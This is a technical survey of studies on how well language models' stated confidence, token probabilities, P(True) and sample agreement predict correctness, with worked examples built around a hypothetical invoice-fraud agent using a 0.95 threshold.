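Early comparisons of confidence signals in chat models reached opposite conclusions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated numbers were better calibrated than conditional probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated numbers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, 2024) favoured token probabilities for less common questions. Kim and Kang (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026) compare these results and show that the better signal can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same.

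The first two results conflict more directly than they appear to. When a model answers without a chain of thought, agreement among repeated samples estimates the probability the model assigns to an answer. Both teams therefore compared stated numbers with roughly the same quantity, though on different questions and with different prompts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

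Tests on newer models have not settled which signal is best. Matta and colleagues asked an open reasoning model with 30 billion parameters 1,500 questions about obscure facts and sampled 16 answers to each. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, ran Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, on four sets of questions. Phalod had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then used P(True) to check each answer. The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The rows for Phalod are for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

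| Study and questions | Stated number | Token probability | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues: obscure facts | 0.559 | – | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues: trivia | 0.700 | 0.841 | – | 0.793 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues: yes/no questions | 0.646 | 0.673 | – | – |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues: school maths | 0.548 | 0.838 | – | – |
| Phalod: school science | – | 0.753 | 0.886 | – |
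| Phalod: popular misconceptions | – | 0.742 | 0.667 | – |

Stated numbers scored lowest in every row that included them. Each of the other three signals scored highest in at least one row.

Matta and colleagues measured calibration error on obscure facts as the root of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than an ordinary average does. The error was 0.251 for agreement, 0.700 for P(True) and 0.778 for stated numbers. P(True) and the stated numbers were near 1 whether or not the answer was right. Agreement was far better, but an error of about 0.25 is still too large for a rule that depends on the difference between 0.80 and 0.95.

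The agreement scores also violated a rule of probability. On two-step questions, Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step once they had supplied the answer to the first. Anyone who gets the whole question right also gets the second step right, so confidence on the whole question should never be higher, but it was for 31.0% of the questions. The invoice agent would make the same error if its samples agreed more often that an employee set up a sham supplier than that the supplier is a sham. Some of these violations must be noise, since each score is based on at most 16 samples. Stated numbers violated the rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because nearly all of them were at the top of the scale, where there is little room for one to exceed another.

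A stated number can be uninformative. On the school maths problems, Llama 3.2 gave an average confidence of 98.8% and got 65% right. The probability of its answer text was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. To turn that probability into a score between 0 and 1, Hobelsberger and colleagues had to rescale it, which they did within each test set, so that the most probable answer gets 1 and the least probable 2% get 0. This leaves the ranking almost unchanged, but a score of 0.95 only means "close to the most probable answer in this batch". A supplier's score would therefore depend on which other suppliers the agent checked that month.

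They also tested CoCoA, a combined measure of uncertainty that multiplies the negative logprob of the answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and ten other samples. The product is high only if the answer is improbable and the other samples disagree with it. CoCoA had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, on three of the four sets, but had the lowest calibration error on only two. On the yes/no questions, which are closest in form to "Are these payments fraudulent?", its AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.673 for the token probability and 0.646 for a stated number. The choice of signal made the least difference on this set, and none of the three ranked answers well.

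How well P(True) worked varied with the kind of question. On the school science questions, a user of the Qwen model who tolerated errors in 10% of accepted answers could accept 46.3% of all answers with P(True) and 33.4% with the options' token probabilities. On the questions about misconceptions, the figures were 0.3% and 11.8%. Phalod suggests that a model may detect that its reasoning is fragile but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. Phalod adds that the two sets of questions differ in many other ways, so the contrast does not establish the cause.

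In the widest survey of models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from subjects such as maths, law and history. They compared each reply's stated number and average token probability with another signal, the degree of doubt in its wording (such as "probably" or "might"), which a separate model scored. The wording consistently gave better calibration and ranking than the other two.

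However, this is weak evidence against label probability. Tao and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the reply, including a short chain of thought, so their token signal mostly measures how predictable the text was. They left out agreement because of the computation it requires. For small models, the wording scores had a high AUROC, but this reflected failure to follow instructions more than doubt about the answer. These models often ignored the instructions, and the judging model treated those replies, many of which were wrong, as highly uncertain. A developer who applied a threshold to wording would also have to trust the judging model to convert "probably" into a number.

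### How many values a signal takes

A signal with a good average score may still have no usable value near the threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four classification tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews with two labels and with five, sorting questions by topic, and judging whether a product matches a search. They found that stated confidence clustered on a few values. Qwen3-32B used no more than 12 distinct values on any task. Its answers on film reviews were an extreme case, with eight distinct values and more than half of the answers at exactly 95%. Changing the scale to 0–9 made the clustering worse, with most answers on the film reviews at 8 or 9.

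Agreement can take even fewer values when there are few samples. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples per question, so with two labels, the share of the most common label can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This matters for scoring the signal, which researchers often do with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), the average accuracy along the curve. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy, when the user has rejected everything.

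Suppose all four samples agree on 80% of the answers, and 75% of those answers are right. A user can only keep or reject this group as a whole. But a straight line from this point to the end of the curve climbs from 75% to 100%, which gives the signal an average accuracy of 87.5% over that stretch. A curve drawn in steps stays at 75%. Signals with fewer possible values gain more from the straight line.

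The table gives the averages for Qwen3-32B over the four tasks. Cost is relative to asking only for the label.

| Signal | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated numbers for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
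| Mean of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Label probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Digit-weighted stated number | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Agreement falls from first of five signals to last when the curve is drawn with steps instead of straight lines. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose label probabilities were unavailable, it fell from first of four to last. Merdjanovska and colleagues checked the published code of several earlier studies and found that it draws straight lines, so some earlier results favoring agreement may be partly due to how the curve was drawn.

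Agreement's last place with four samples may partly reflect the small number of samples. When Matta and colleagues went from 4 samples to 16, the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.436 to 0.339 on average across six models. But agreement also came last on AUROC, at 0.573, and the straight line does not affect that measure. If a model returns the same label in nearly every run, agreement can barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones, however many samples the developer takes.

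The last row of the table is a remedy for the clustering of stated numbers. When a model writes "95", the software normally takes the number as it stands and ignores how probable each digit was. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead compute an average over the possible digits:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

where each sum runs over d from 0 to 9 and the result is a percentage. Suppose the model writes "95" for the suspicious supplier, with a probability of 0.7 for 9 as the tens digit, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7. The tens contribute 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1, the units contribute 4.8. The weighted confidence is 90.8%, well below the threshold that the written number meets.

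The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The interface returns the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. An exact average would also need the units probabilities after 8 and after 7, which means running the model again for each. If the units digit averaged 2.5 in those cases, the exact figure in the example would be 90.1% and the formula would be off by 0.7 points. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because the tens digit affects the result far more than the units digit does.

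Weighting gave 630 to 2,227 distinct values, depending on the task. To get at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the plain stated number but only 28.1% with the weighted one. Weighting takes no more computation than asking for a stated number, but it requires access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

The finer values were barely more accurate, with calibration error falling from 0.235 to 0.234. A developer also can't reuse an old threshold on the new scale. If the units digit averages 5, the weighted score reaches 95% only when the model is certain that the tens digit is 9. Many suppliers that the model had rated at exactly 95% would score slightly below the threshold, and a rule that used to apply to all of them could stop applying to most. The developer would have to choose a new threshold using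 cases with known outcomes.

### The text before the answer

Kim and Kang varied only the text that comes before an answer when researchers read its token probability, which most comparisons don't report. They held the answer, the stated number and the verdict on correctness fixed.

Kim and Kang tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. They used the prompt from Tian and colleagues, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. The answer's token score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They calculated this score twice, once with the answer placed after the bare question and "Answer:", and once in the original prompt, where the model had produced it after "Guess:".

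The token score's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question, barely better than chance, and 0.757 in the original prompt. The stated number was the same in both contexts, with an average AUROC of 0.702. A researcher who used the bare question would therefore conclude that stated numbers rank answers better, while one who used the original prompt would usually conclude the opposite. The better signal flipped in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the 95% intervals supported the difference in both contexts. In all 20, the token score ranked answers better in the original prompt than after the bare question.

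The token score's average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as in the original prompt (0.308), even though its mean value rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The mean was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 in the original prompt, so errors in opposite directions produced almost the same average ECE. With a threshold of 0.95, the score after the bare question would hardly ever permit a report, while the score in the original prompt might permit far too many. Within single combinations, the context did change the ECE, and the signal with the better ECE also changed in 8 cases.

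Kim and Kang then changed the prompt in smaller steps. Moving "Answer:" from the question to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Adding an instruction that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the stated number's advantage, taking it from 0.153 AUROC ahead to 0.019 behind. One plausible explanation is that a chat model given only a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects its style. Kim and Kang don't attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

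Context should matter less for the fraud question than for trivia, because the verdict can be a single token. When Kim and Kang had the models answer by picking a letter from a list of options, changing the context moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. The level of the score was less stable. For one of the five models, changing the context moved the gap in calibration error by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other. A developer who forces the verdict into a single token can therefore expect a steadier ranking, but still has to set the threshold under the exact prompt that the agent will use, because Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

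Stated numbers depend on wording too. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. Two correct spellings of the same answer differed by 0.114 in stated confidence, and the spelling that the models tended to use got the higher number. A right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got exactly the same number. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. If the company uses a second model to check the invoice agent's finding, the checker's number would be a weak guide to whether the finding is right, and would depend partly on how the agent had phrased it.

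### Accuracy as a confounder

When the models or prompts under comparison differ in accuracy, calibration scores also combine that difference with any difference in how they express confidence. Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, but one gets 90% right and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, although they express confidence identically. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Across 40 comparisons between models, they found that a larger lead in accuracy went with a larger apparent lead in calibration, with a correlation of −0.670 (negative because a lower ECE is better).

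Yang and colleagues propose three corrections. One compares the two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another gives more weight to the stronger model's mistakes until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. The third has both models judge the same pool of answers. They applied these corrections to pairs of larger and smaller models, and to models with and without a reasoning mode, using stated numbers, P(True) and agreement. In 71.7% of 120 cases, at least one correction overturned the raw ECE ranking.

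These reversals concern which model is better calibrated, but the same confounder can affect a comparison of signals if asking for a number changes the answers. In the trivia test by Hobelsberger and colleagues, Llama 3.2 got about 50% right when it also had to state its confidence and 61% when it did not. The stated number had a calibration error of 0.309, against 0.147 for the token probability, and the extra wrong answers may explain part of that gap. Kim and Kang avoid this problem by using both signals to score the same answers.

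The corrections can also mislead. A model that always states 0.90 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% gives it an ECE of 0.30, which ranks it below the weaker model. The method that uses only shared outcomes can mislead in a similar way, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. A reversal is therefore a sign that the raw ranking depends on accuracy, but it does not prove that the corrected ranking is the true one. For the fraud rule, the raw figure is closer to what the company needs, because the company uses one model and needs to know how often that model's scores above 0.95 are right at its actual accuracy.

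### Why the rankings differ

Studies disagree partly because they use "token probability" to mean different things. In one study it means the probability of a class label, in another the summed logprobs of a whole answer option, and in a third an average over an entire reply. A poor result for the average over a reply doesn't show how well the probability of a yes/no label would work.

How well a signal works depends on the model. On the school science questions, with the same prompts and code, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 with Phalod's Qwen model but 0.463, slightly worse than chance, with a reasoning model of similar size that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one.

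The form of the question probably explains much of the variation in how well agreement works. A model that doesn't know an obscure date can guess dozens of different dates, so its repeated answers tend to disagree. A yes/no question leaves only one alternative, and a slight lean toward "yes" can produce ten identical answers. This fits the results, in which agreement worked well on obscure facts and trivia but poorly on text classification. If this explanation is right, the good results for agreement come from the type of question least like a fraud verdict.

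The rule for marking answers also affects the result. When Kim and Kang counted only exact matches as correct, instead of also accepting answers that contained the reference answer, the calibration gap between the two signals moved by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. Changing how they estimated ECE never moved the gap by more than 0.027 on average. It is therefore more important for a comparison to report its prompt than its number of bins.

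### Judging from partial evidence

Nearly all of these questions have an answer that the model could in principle know or work out, so when it is unsure, it is because it lacks knowledge. The invoice agent's file, however, may not contain enough evidence to determine whether the supplier committed fraud. If 70% of suppliers with such a file are fraudulent, a perfect model should give a 0.70 probability of fraud, and knowing more about accounting would not raise that number.

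Agreement is a poor signal in this situation even if the model makes no mistake. When the probability of fraud is 0.70, a model that correctly identifies fraud as the likelier explanation can answer "yes" every time it is asked whether the payments are fraudulent, so agreement is 1.0. The label probability can also approach 1.0 if later training has rewarded the model for picking the likelier verdict. Asking the model to state a probability at least targets the right quantity, though the results above give little reason to trust the reply.

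*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this problem. It compared 27 ways of computing confidence, of which 10 used token probabilities, 13 used repeated samples and 4 used the model's own assessment. Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis after seeing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information in each patient case. The cases came from DDXPlus (171 synthetic patients), MediTOD (231 doctor–patient conversations) and MedQA (181 cases from medical exams, with the answer options removed). Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models saw more of each case, and the study tested whether confidence rose with it.

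The table shows the correlation between confidence and accuracy for five of the signals. Some of them need access that was not available for GPT-4.1.

| Signal | Llama: DDXPlus | Llama: MediTOD | Llama: MedQA | GPT-4.1: DDXPlus | GPT-4.1: MediTOD | GPT-4.1: MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| Stated numbers for several guesses | 0.814 | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.269 | 0.587 | 0.552 |
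| Agreement | 0.555 | 0.285 | 0.865 | 0.105 | 0.356 | 0.834 |
| Average token probability | 0.794 | 0.306 | 0.994 | – | – | – |
| Share of repeated checks that answer "True" | 0.364 | 0.232 | 0.585 | – | – | – |

As the evidence grew, a plain stated number rose far more consistently than agreement among repeated samples did. It also did better than asking for several guesses, although that format improved GPT-4.1's calibration on ordinary open-ended questions in Wang, Ma and Liu's test.

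This is the best evidence so far in favour of stated numbers for the fraud case, but it is weaker than the coefficients make it look. The reported p-values are consistent with a correlation over only six points, one for each level of information. Correlation also ignores scale. If accuracy rose steadily from 20% to 70% while stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95, the coefficient would be close to 1 even though every stated number would be far too high. When Ren and colleagues tested how well the signals separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, the self-assessments did better than the others on DDXPlus and MediTOD but poorly on MedQA, where signals from repeated samples did best.

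Two of their examples show how the other signals fail. Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which takes five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the remaining tokens were almost certain once "Ant" was written, so the average token probability was 0.754. A one-token verdict avoids this problem. Agreement between repeated samples failed for patients with little more than a fever, who could equally have had flu, a cold or pneumonia. The model kept answering "flu" because flu is common, so agreement was high even though the evidence was weak.

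Ren and colleagues conclude that a confidence score should also measure whether the information is sufficient, and they built MedConf to do so. The model proposes a diagnosis, retrieves passages about it from medical texts and turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance. It then checks the list against what the patient has said, marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, and uses the results to state a confidence from 0 to 100. In their example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a diagnosis of appendicitis with a confidence of 30, because several decisive symptoms are still missing. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. An average that includes weak methods is easy to beat, and Ren and colleagues were testing their own method.

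The procedure would transfer naturally to the invoice agent, which could list the records it would expect to find if the supplier were a sham and mark each as present, missing or contradicted. But it would not supply a number that someone has checked near 0.95. The medical cases have a recorded diagnosis, so researchers can score a judgment made from a fifth of the file. Even so, if a fifth of the 171 DDXPlus cases had scores above 0.95, there would be only 34 to check. If all 34 diagnoses were correct, that would establish an accuracy of only about 0.92 or more with 95% confidence. To test its threshold directly, a company would need several times as many suppliers with similar evidence, and an investigator's finding on each of them.

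## Experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning

Many of the comparisons above measured the confidence of a model that answered immediately. An agent that investigates a supplier reasons first, often at length, and this changes what the probability of its verdict measures.

Suppose the invoice agent's chain of thought ends with "The shared bank account rules out an innocent explanation, so these payments are fraudulent. Verdict:". Even a reader who thinks the argument is bad can guess the next word. A language model has learned to continue text consistently, so it gives "fraud" a probability close to 1. That probability mostly measures how well the verdict fits the text the model has written.

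Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In their opening example, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the right answer is 2. It makes the same mistake with and without reasoning, but its confidence climbs as the chain converges on 3 and ends up higher than it was without reasoning. They define the shift as

Δs = s(ŷ | x, r) − s(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the model's answer, x the question, r the reasoning and s a score computed from the answer's token probabilities. If reasoning helped the model tell whether it was right, Δs would be larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Implicit answer conditioning predicts about the same rise for both. To check, they cut chains of thought at successive points, added the marker that opens the answer, and read the probability of the answer that the full chain led to. It rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or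 wrong.

The ranking probably gets worse because the scores crowd together. When right and wrong answers both score around 0.99, small differences unrelated to the evidence can decide which ranks higher. An equal rise alone wouldn't change the ranking, since adding 0.1 to every score keeps the order the same.

### Results with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues tested four open vision-language models: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), InternVL3 (9 billion), and Qwen3-VL (8 billion and 32 billion). Each model answered four sets of questions, once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step. MathVista contains maths problems with diagrams, MMMU-Pro has expert-level exam questions shown as images, and OK-VQA has questions about photographs whose answers require outside knowledge. The researchers included the fourth set, Oxford-IIIT Pet, as a control in which reasoning should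 help little, since the task is only to name the breed of a cat or dog.

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers and 0 for a random one. All rows are for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the last column is for a version that its developers trained to reason. In the "yes/no check", which is similar to P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is right. The score is the normalized probability that it replies "yes". Agreement is based on ten samples.

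| Questions | Signal | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MathVista | Yes/no check | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| MathVista | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MMMU-Pro | Yes/no check | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| MMMU-Pro | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
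| OK-VQA | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| OK-VQA | Yes/no check | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| OK-VQA | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Pet breeds | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds | Yes/no check | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%. It halved the PRR of the answer probability but nearly doubled the PRR of agreement. The reasoning-trained model reached 80.3% accuracy, but its answer probability was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

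The other models followed the same pattern. Four models and four sets of questions make 16 combinations. Without reasoning, the answer probability ranked answers better than agreement did in all 16. With prompted reasoning, agreement was better in 15. (The two signals rank slightly different answers, because agreement scores the majority answer of ten samples and the answer probability scores a single reply.)

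Limiting the answer to one token doesn't prevent the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to MMMU-Pro were always a single token, and the PRR of the answer probability still fell from 0.450 to 0.123. Forcing the invoice agent to answer "yes" or "no" avoids the trouble with long answers described earlier, but the agent still produces that token after its reasoning.

Calibration changed in the same direction as the rankings. With reasoning, the calibration error of the answer probability rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200, while the calibration error of agreement fell in all 16. Even so, the error of agreement after prompted reasoning was between 0.103 and 0.542, far too large for a threshold of 0.95.

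Sampling several chains helps only if the software compares their answers. Welch and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the negative logprob of whatever answer each of the ten chains reached. Ten chains that end in ten different answers, each with a probability of 0.99, look almost certain by this measure. On MathVista, its PRR fell from 0.440 to 0.279 with prompted reasoning and to 0.036 in the reasoning-trained model, but on MMMU-Pro it rose to 0.556 in the reasoning-trained model. A developer who averages label probabilities over chains should average the probability of one fixed verdict, such as "fraud", across all the chains.

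Prompted reasoning raised the yes/no check's PRR in 6 of the 16 combinations and lowered it in 10. The check's PRR was also lower on all four sets in the reasoning-trained model than in the model that answered directly. In the reasoning condition, the model is also prompted to explain why it is or isn't confident before it replies "yes" or "no". That explanation could make the reply predictable in the same way, although Welch and colleagues found no systematic inflation of this score.

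The pet breeds are the exception to the good results for agreement. With prompted reasoning, the PRR of agreement fell in all four models, from 0.525 to 0.264 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.382 to 0.328 in the larger model from the same family. The calibration error of agreement also fell, so the signal ranked answers worse even though its average level moved closer to the actual accuracy. The cause is unclear. Naming a breed is mostly recognition, and describing the ears and coat in words may add variation between samples without adding evidence. Some fraud verdicts may also depend on recognition, as when an experienced auditor spots a pattern at a glance, so reasoning may not improve agreement on a company's own cases.

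### Removing the answer from the reasoning

Welch and colleagues tested the proposed cause by editing the chains. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its eventual answer, replaced every exact mention of that answer with a mask, and recomputed the answer's probability. Accuracy couldn't change, because the answer stayed the same. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

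| Condition | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer brought the PRR almost back to its level without reasoning, while random masking had little effect. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer in the chain caused most of the loss on these questions. On MathVista, hiding the answer recovered much less. A chain can lead to "12" without containing it, for example by including "3 times 4". Random masking lowered the PRR on MathVista, perhaps because it destroyed steps of the calculation.

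More frequent mentions of the answer in the chain raised the answer probability, even among wrong answers. Agreement and the yes/no check showed almost no such link. The length of the chain doesn't explain the inflation, because longer chains went with lower confidence, even when Welch and colleagues compared correct answers only with other correct answers and wrong answers only with other wrong ones.

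In an extreme version of the experiment, run on 200 MathVista questions, the model reasoned and answered, then did so again with all its earlier text still in view. After one round, the probability it gave its answer was close to 1, although it was not becoming more accurate. An agent that returns to the same supplier many times in one run is in a similar position.

### Does it hold for text alone?

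All of these results come from models given images. Welch and colleagues argue that images make the problem worse, because the reasoning can settle on a conclusion while the picture remains ambiguous. Their further claim that this mismatch doesn't occur in text-only models is doubtful, since a supplier's file can be just as ambiguous as a blurred photograph and nothing in the mechanism requires an image.

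Some evidence from text-only models suggests the same effect. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how much the text before an answer can raise its token score, and Wang, Wei and colleagues found that token probabilities did little to distinguish sound reasoning chains from faulty ones. Neither result measures how a verdict's probability changes as a text-only model reasons, so although the effect probably occurs in these models too, its size may be different.

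For stated numbers, training may matter as much as the reasoning text. Finlay and colleagues trained two text models on maths problems with a reward for correct answers only. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence after reasoning fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in the smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in the larger one. Both models solved more problems after training, but their stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

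### Stated confidence and the thinking budget

Several developers let users set how long a model reasons before it answers, usually by limiting the number of tokens. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and the question the same. Their results look contradictory, partly because the studies measure different things.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini for an answer and a confidence at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Averaged over five sets of questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the abstract states that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high reasoning and the calibration error fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy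 was already high, little changed. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and more reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On those questions, the calibration error rose much more than accuracy did.

They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high reasoning, which means both models became more confident in their wrong answers. But selecting only these questions makes the effect look worse than it is. If confidence also rose on the questions that the models always got right, overall calibration could still have improved.

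Another result matters more for a threshold near 0.95. As reasoning deepened, more answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 95%, and a smaller share of those answers was right. A company that set its threshold with the model on low reasoning and then switched to high would accept more answers, and more of them would be wrong.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reach a more negative conclusion about reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, using a different task. They took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists label many claims with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. They hid the labels and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7%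 at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The predicted labels were also too confident on average, by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how firmly experts classify substances as causes of cancer, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

"Calibration" here means matching the experts' confidence in a claim, not the model's chance of being right. In one respect, this task is closer to the fraud case than a quiz is, because the model has to judge how strong the evidence for a claim is. But the model doesn't see that evidence, so reasoning for longer gives it no new information. The test also had only 300 climate statements, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, and the early gain could easily be chance.

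When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy jumped to 88.3%. They conclude that access to information limits the model more than the amount of reasoning does. That may be true, but the IPCC prints each label directly after its statement, so the model could have found the labels in its search results.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) present the weakest evidence of the papers in this section. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, they propose that a model commits to a hypothesis early and then writes text that supports it, so that beyond some reasoning budget its confidence grows but its accuracy doesn't. Their proofs assume that the reasoning never changes the first hypothesis, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and they acknowledge that real models do revise. For the experiment, they gave a small Llama model 47 trick questions with four prompts, ranging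 from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. Errors in different bins can cancel out in the overall gap between confidence and accuracy but not in the ECE, so the ECE can never be smaller than that gap. If the gap is correct, heavy reasoning halved the overconfidence, which is the opposite of what the title suggests. Mean confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99, and the improvement came from higher accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath also acknowledge that only 42% of all replies were usable, that uncertain replies may have been the most likely to be unusable, and that they tested their larger model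 only without reasoning.

However, Welch and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) as finding that slow, deliberate reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence in text-only models. This needn't conflict with the results above. If a model nearly always states about 95%, its calibration improves when reasoning makes it right more often and worsens when reasoning only makes it more confident. Mei and colleagues found that calibration error fell as accuracy rose in all four reasoning models they tested, though the relationship was weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

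Mei and colleagues compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence with instructions to think step by step, to give a confidence for each step, or to list five guesses. The choice of prompt hardly changed these models' calibration, presumably because they reason whether or not the prompt tells them to.

Having a model review finished reasoning improved the calibration of some models but worsened that of others. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it how likely the original answer was to be right. A neutral prompt slightly increased the average calibration error. A prompt that asked for flaws in the reasoning reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. These models date from early 2025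 or before, so a developer would have to repeat the test with their own model and exact prompt.

### One number before reasoning and one after

A confidence stated before reasoning can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but it can't distinguish good attempts at the same question from bad ones. Experiments by Finlay and colleagues show how much this limitation matters. Two of the methods they compared trained the model towards the same target, the share of sampled attempts at a question that succeed, but one asked the model for its confidence before reasoning and the other asked after the answer.

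| Model and test questions | AUROC, asked before | AUROC, asked after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, maths | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| 7 billion parameters, trivia | 0.606 | 0.840 |
| 30 billion parameters, maths | 0.508 | 0.787 |
| 30 billion parameters, trivia | 0.495 | 0.868 |

As mentioned earlier, the larger model's early number is nearly constant. Such collapse seems to be a recurring risk. When Finlay and colleagues first trained their own method, CALIBER, to produce both numbers at once, the early number collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They had to train the early number alone first, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model.

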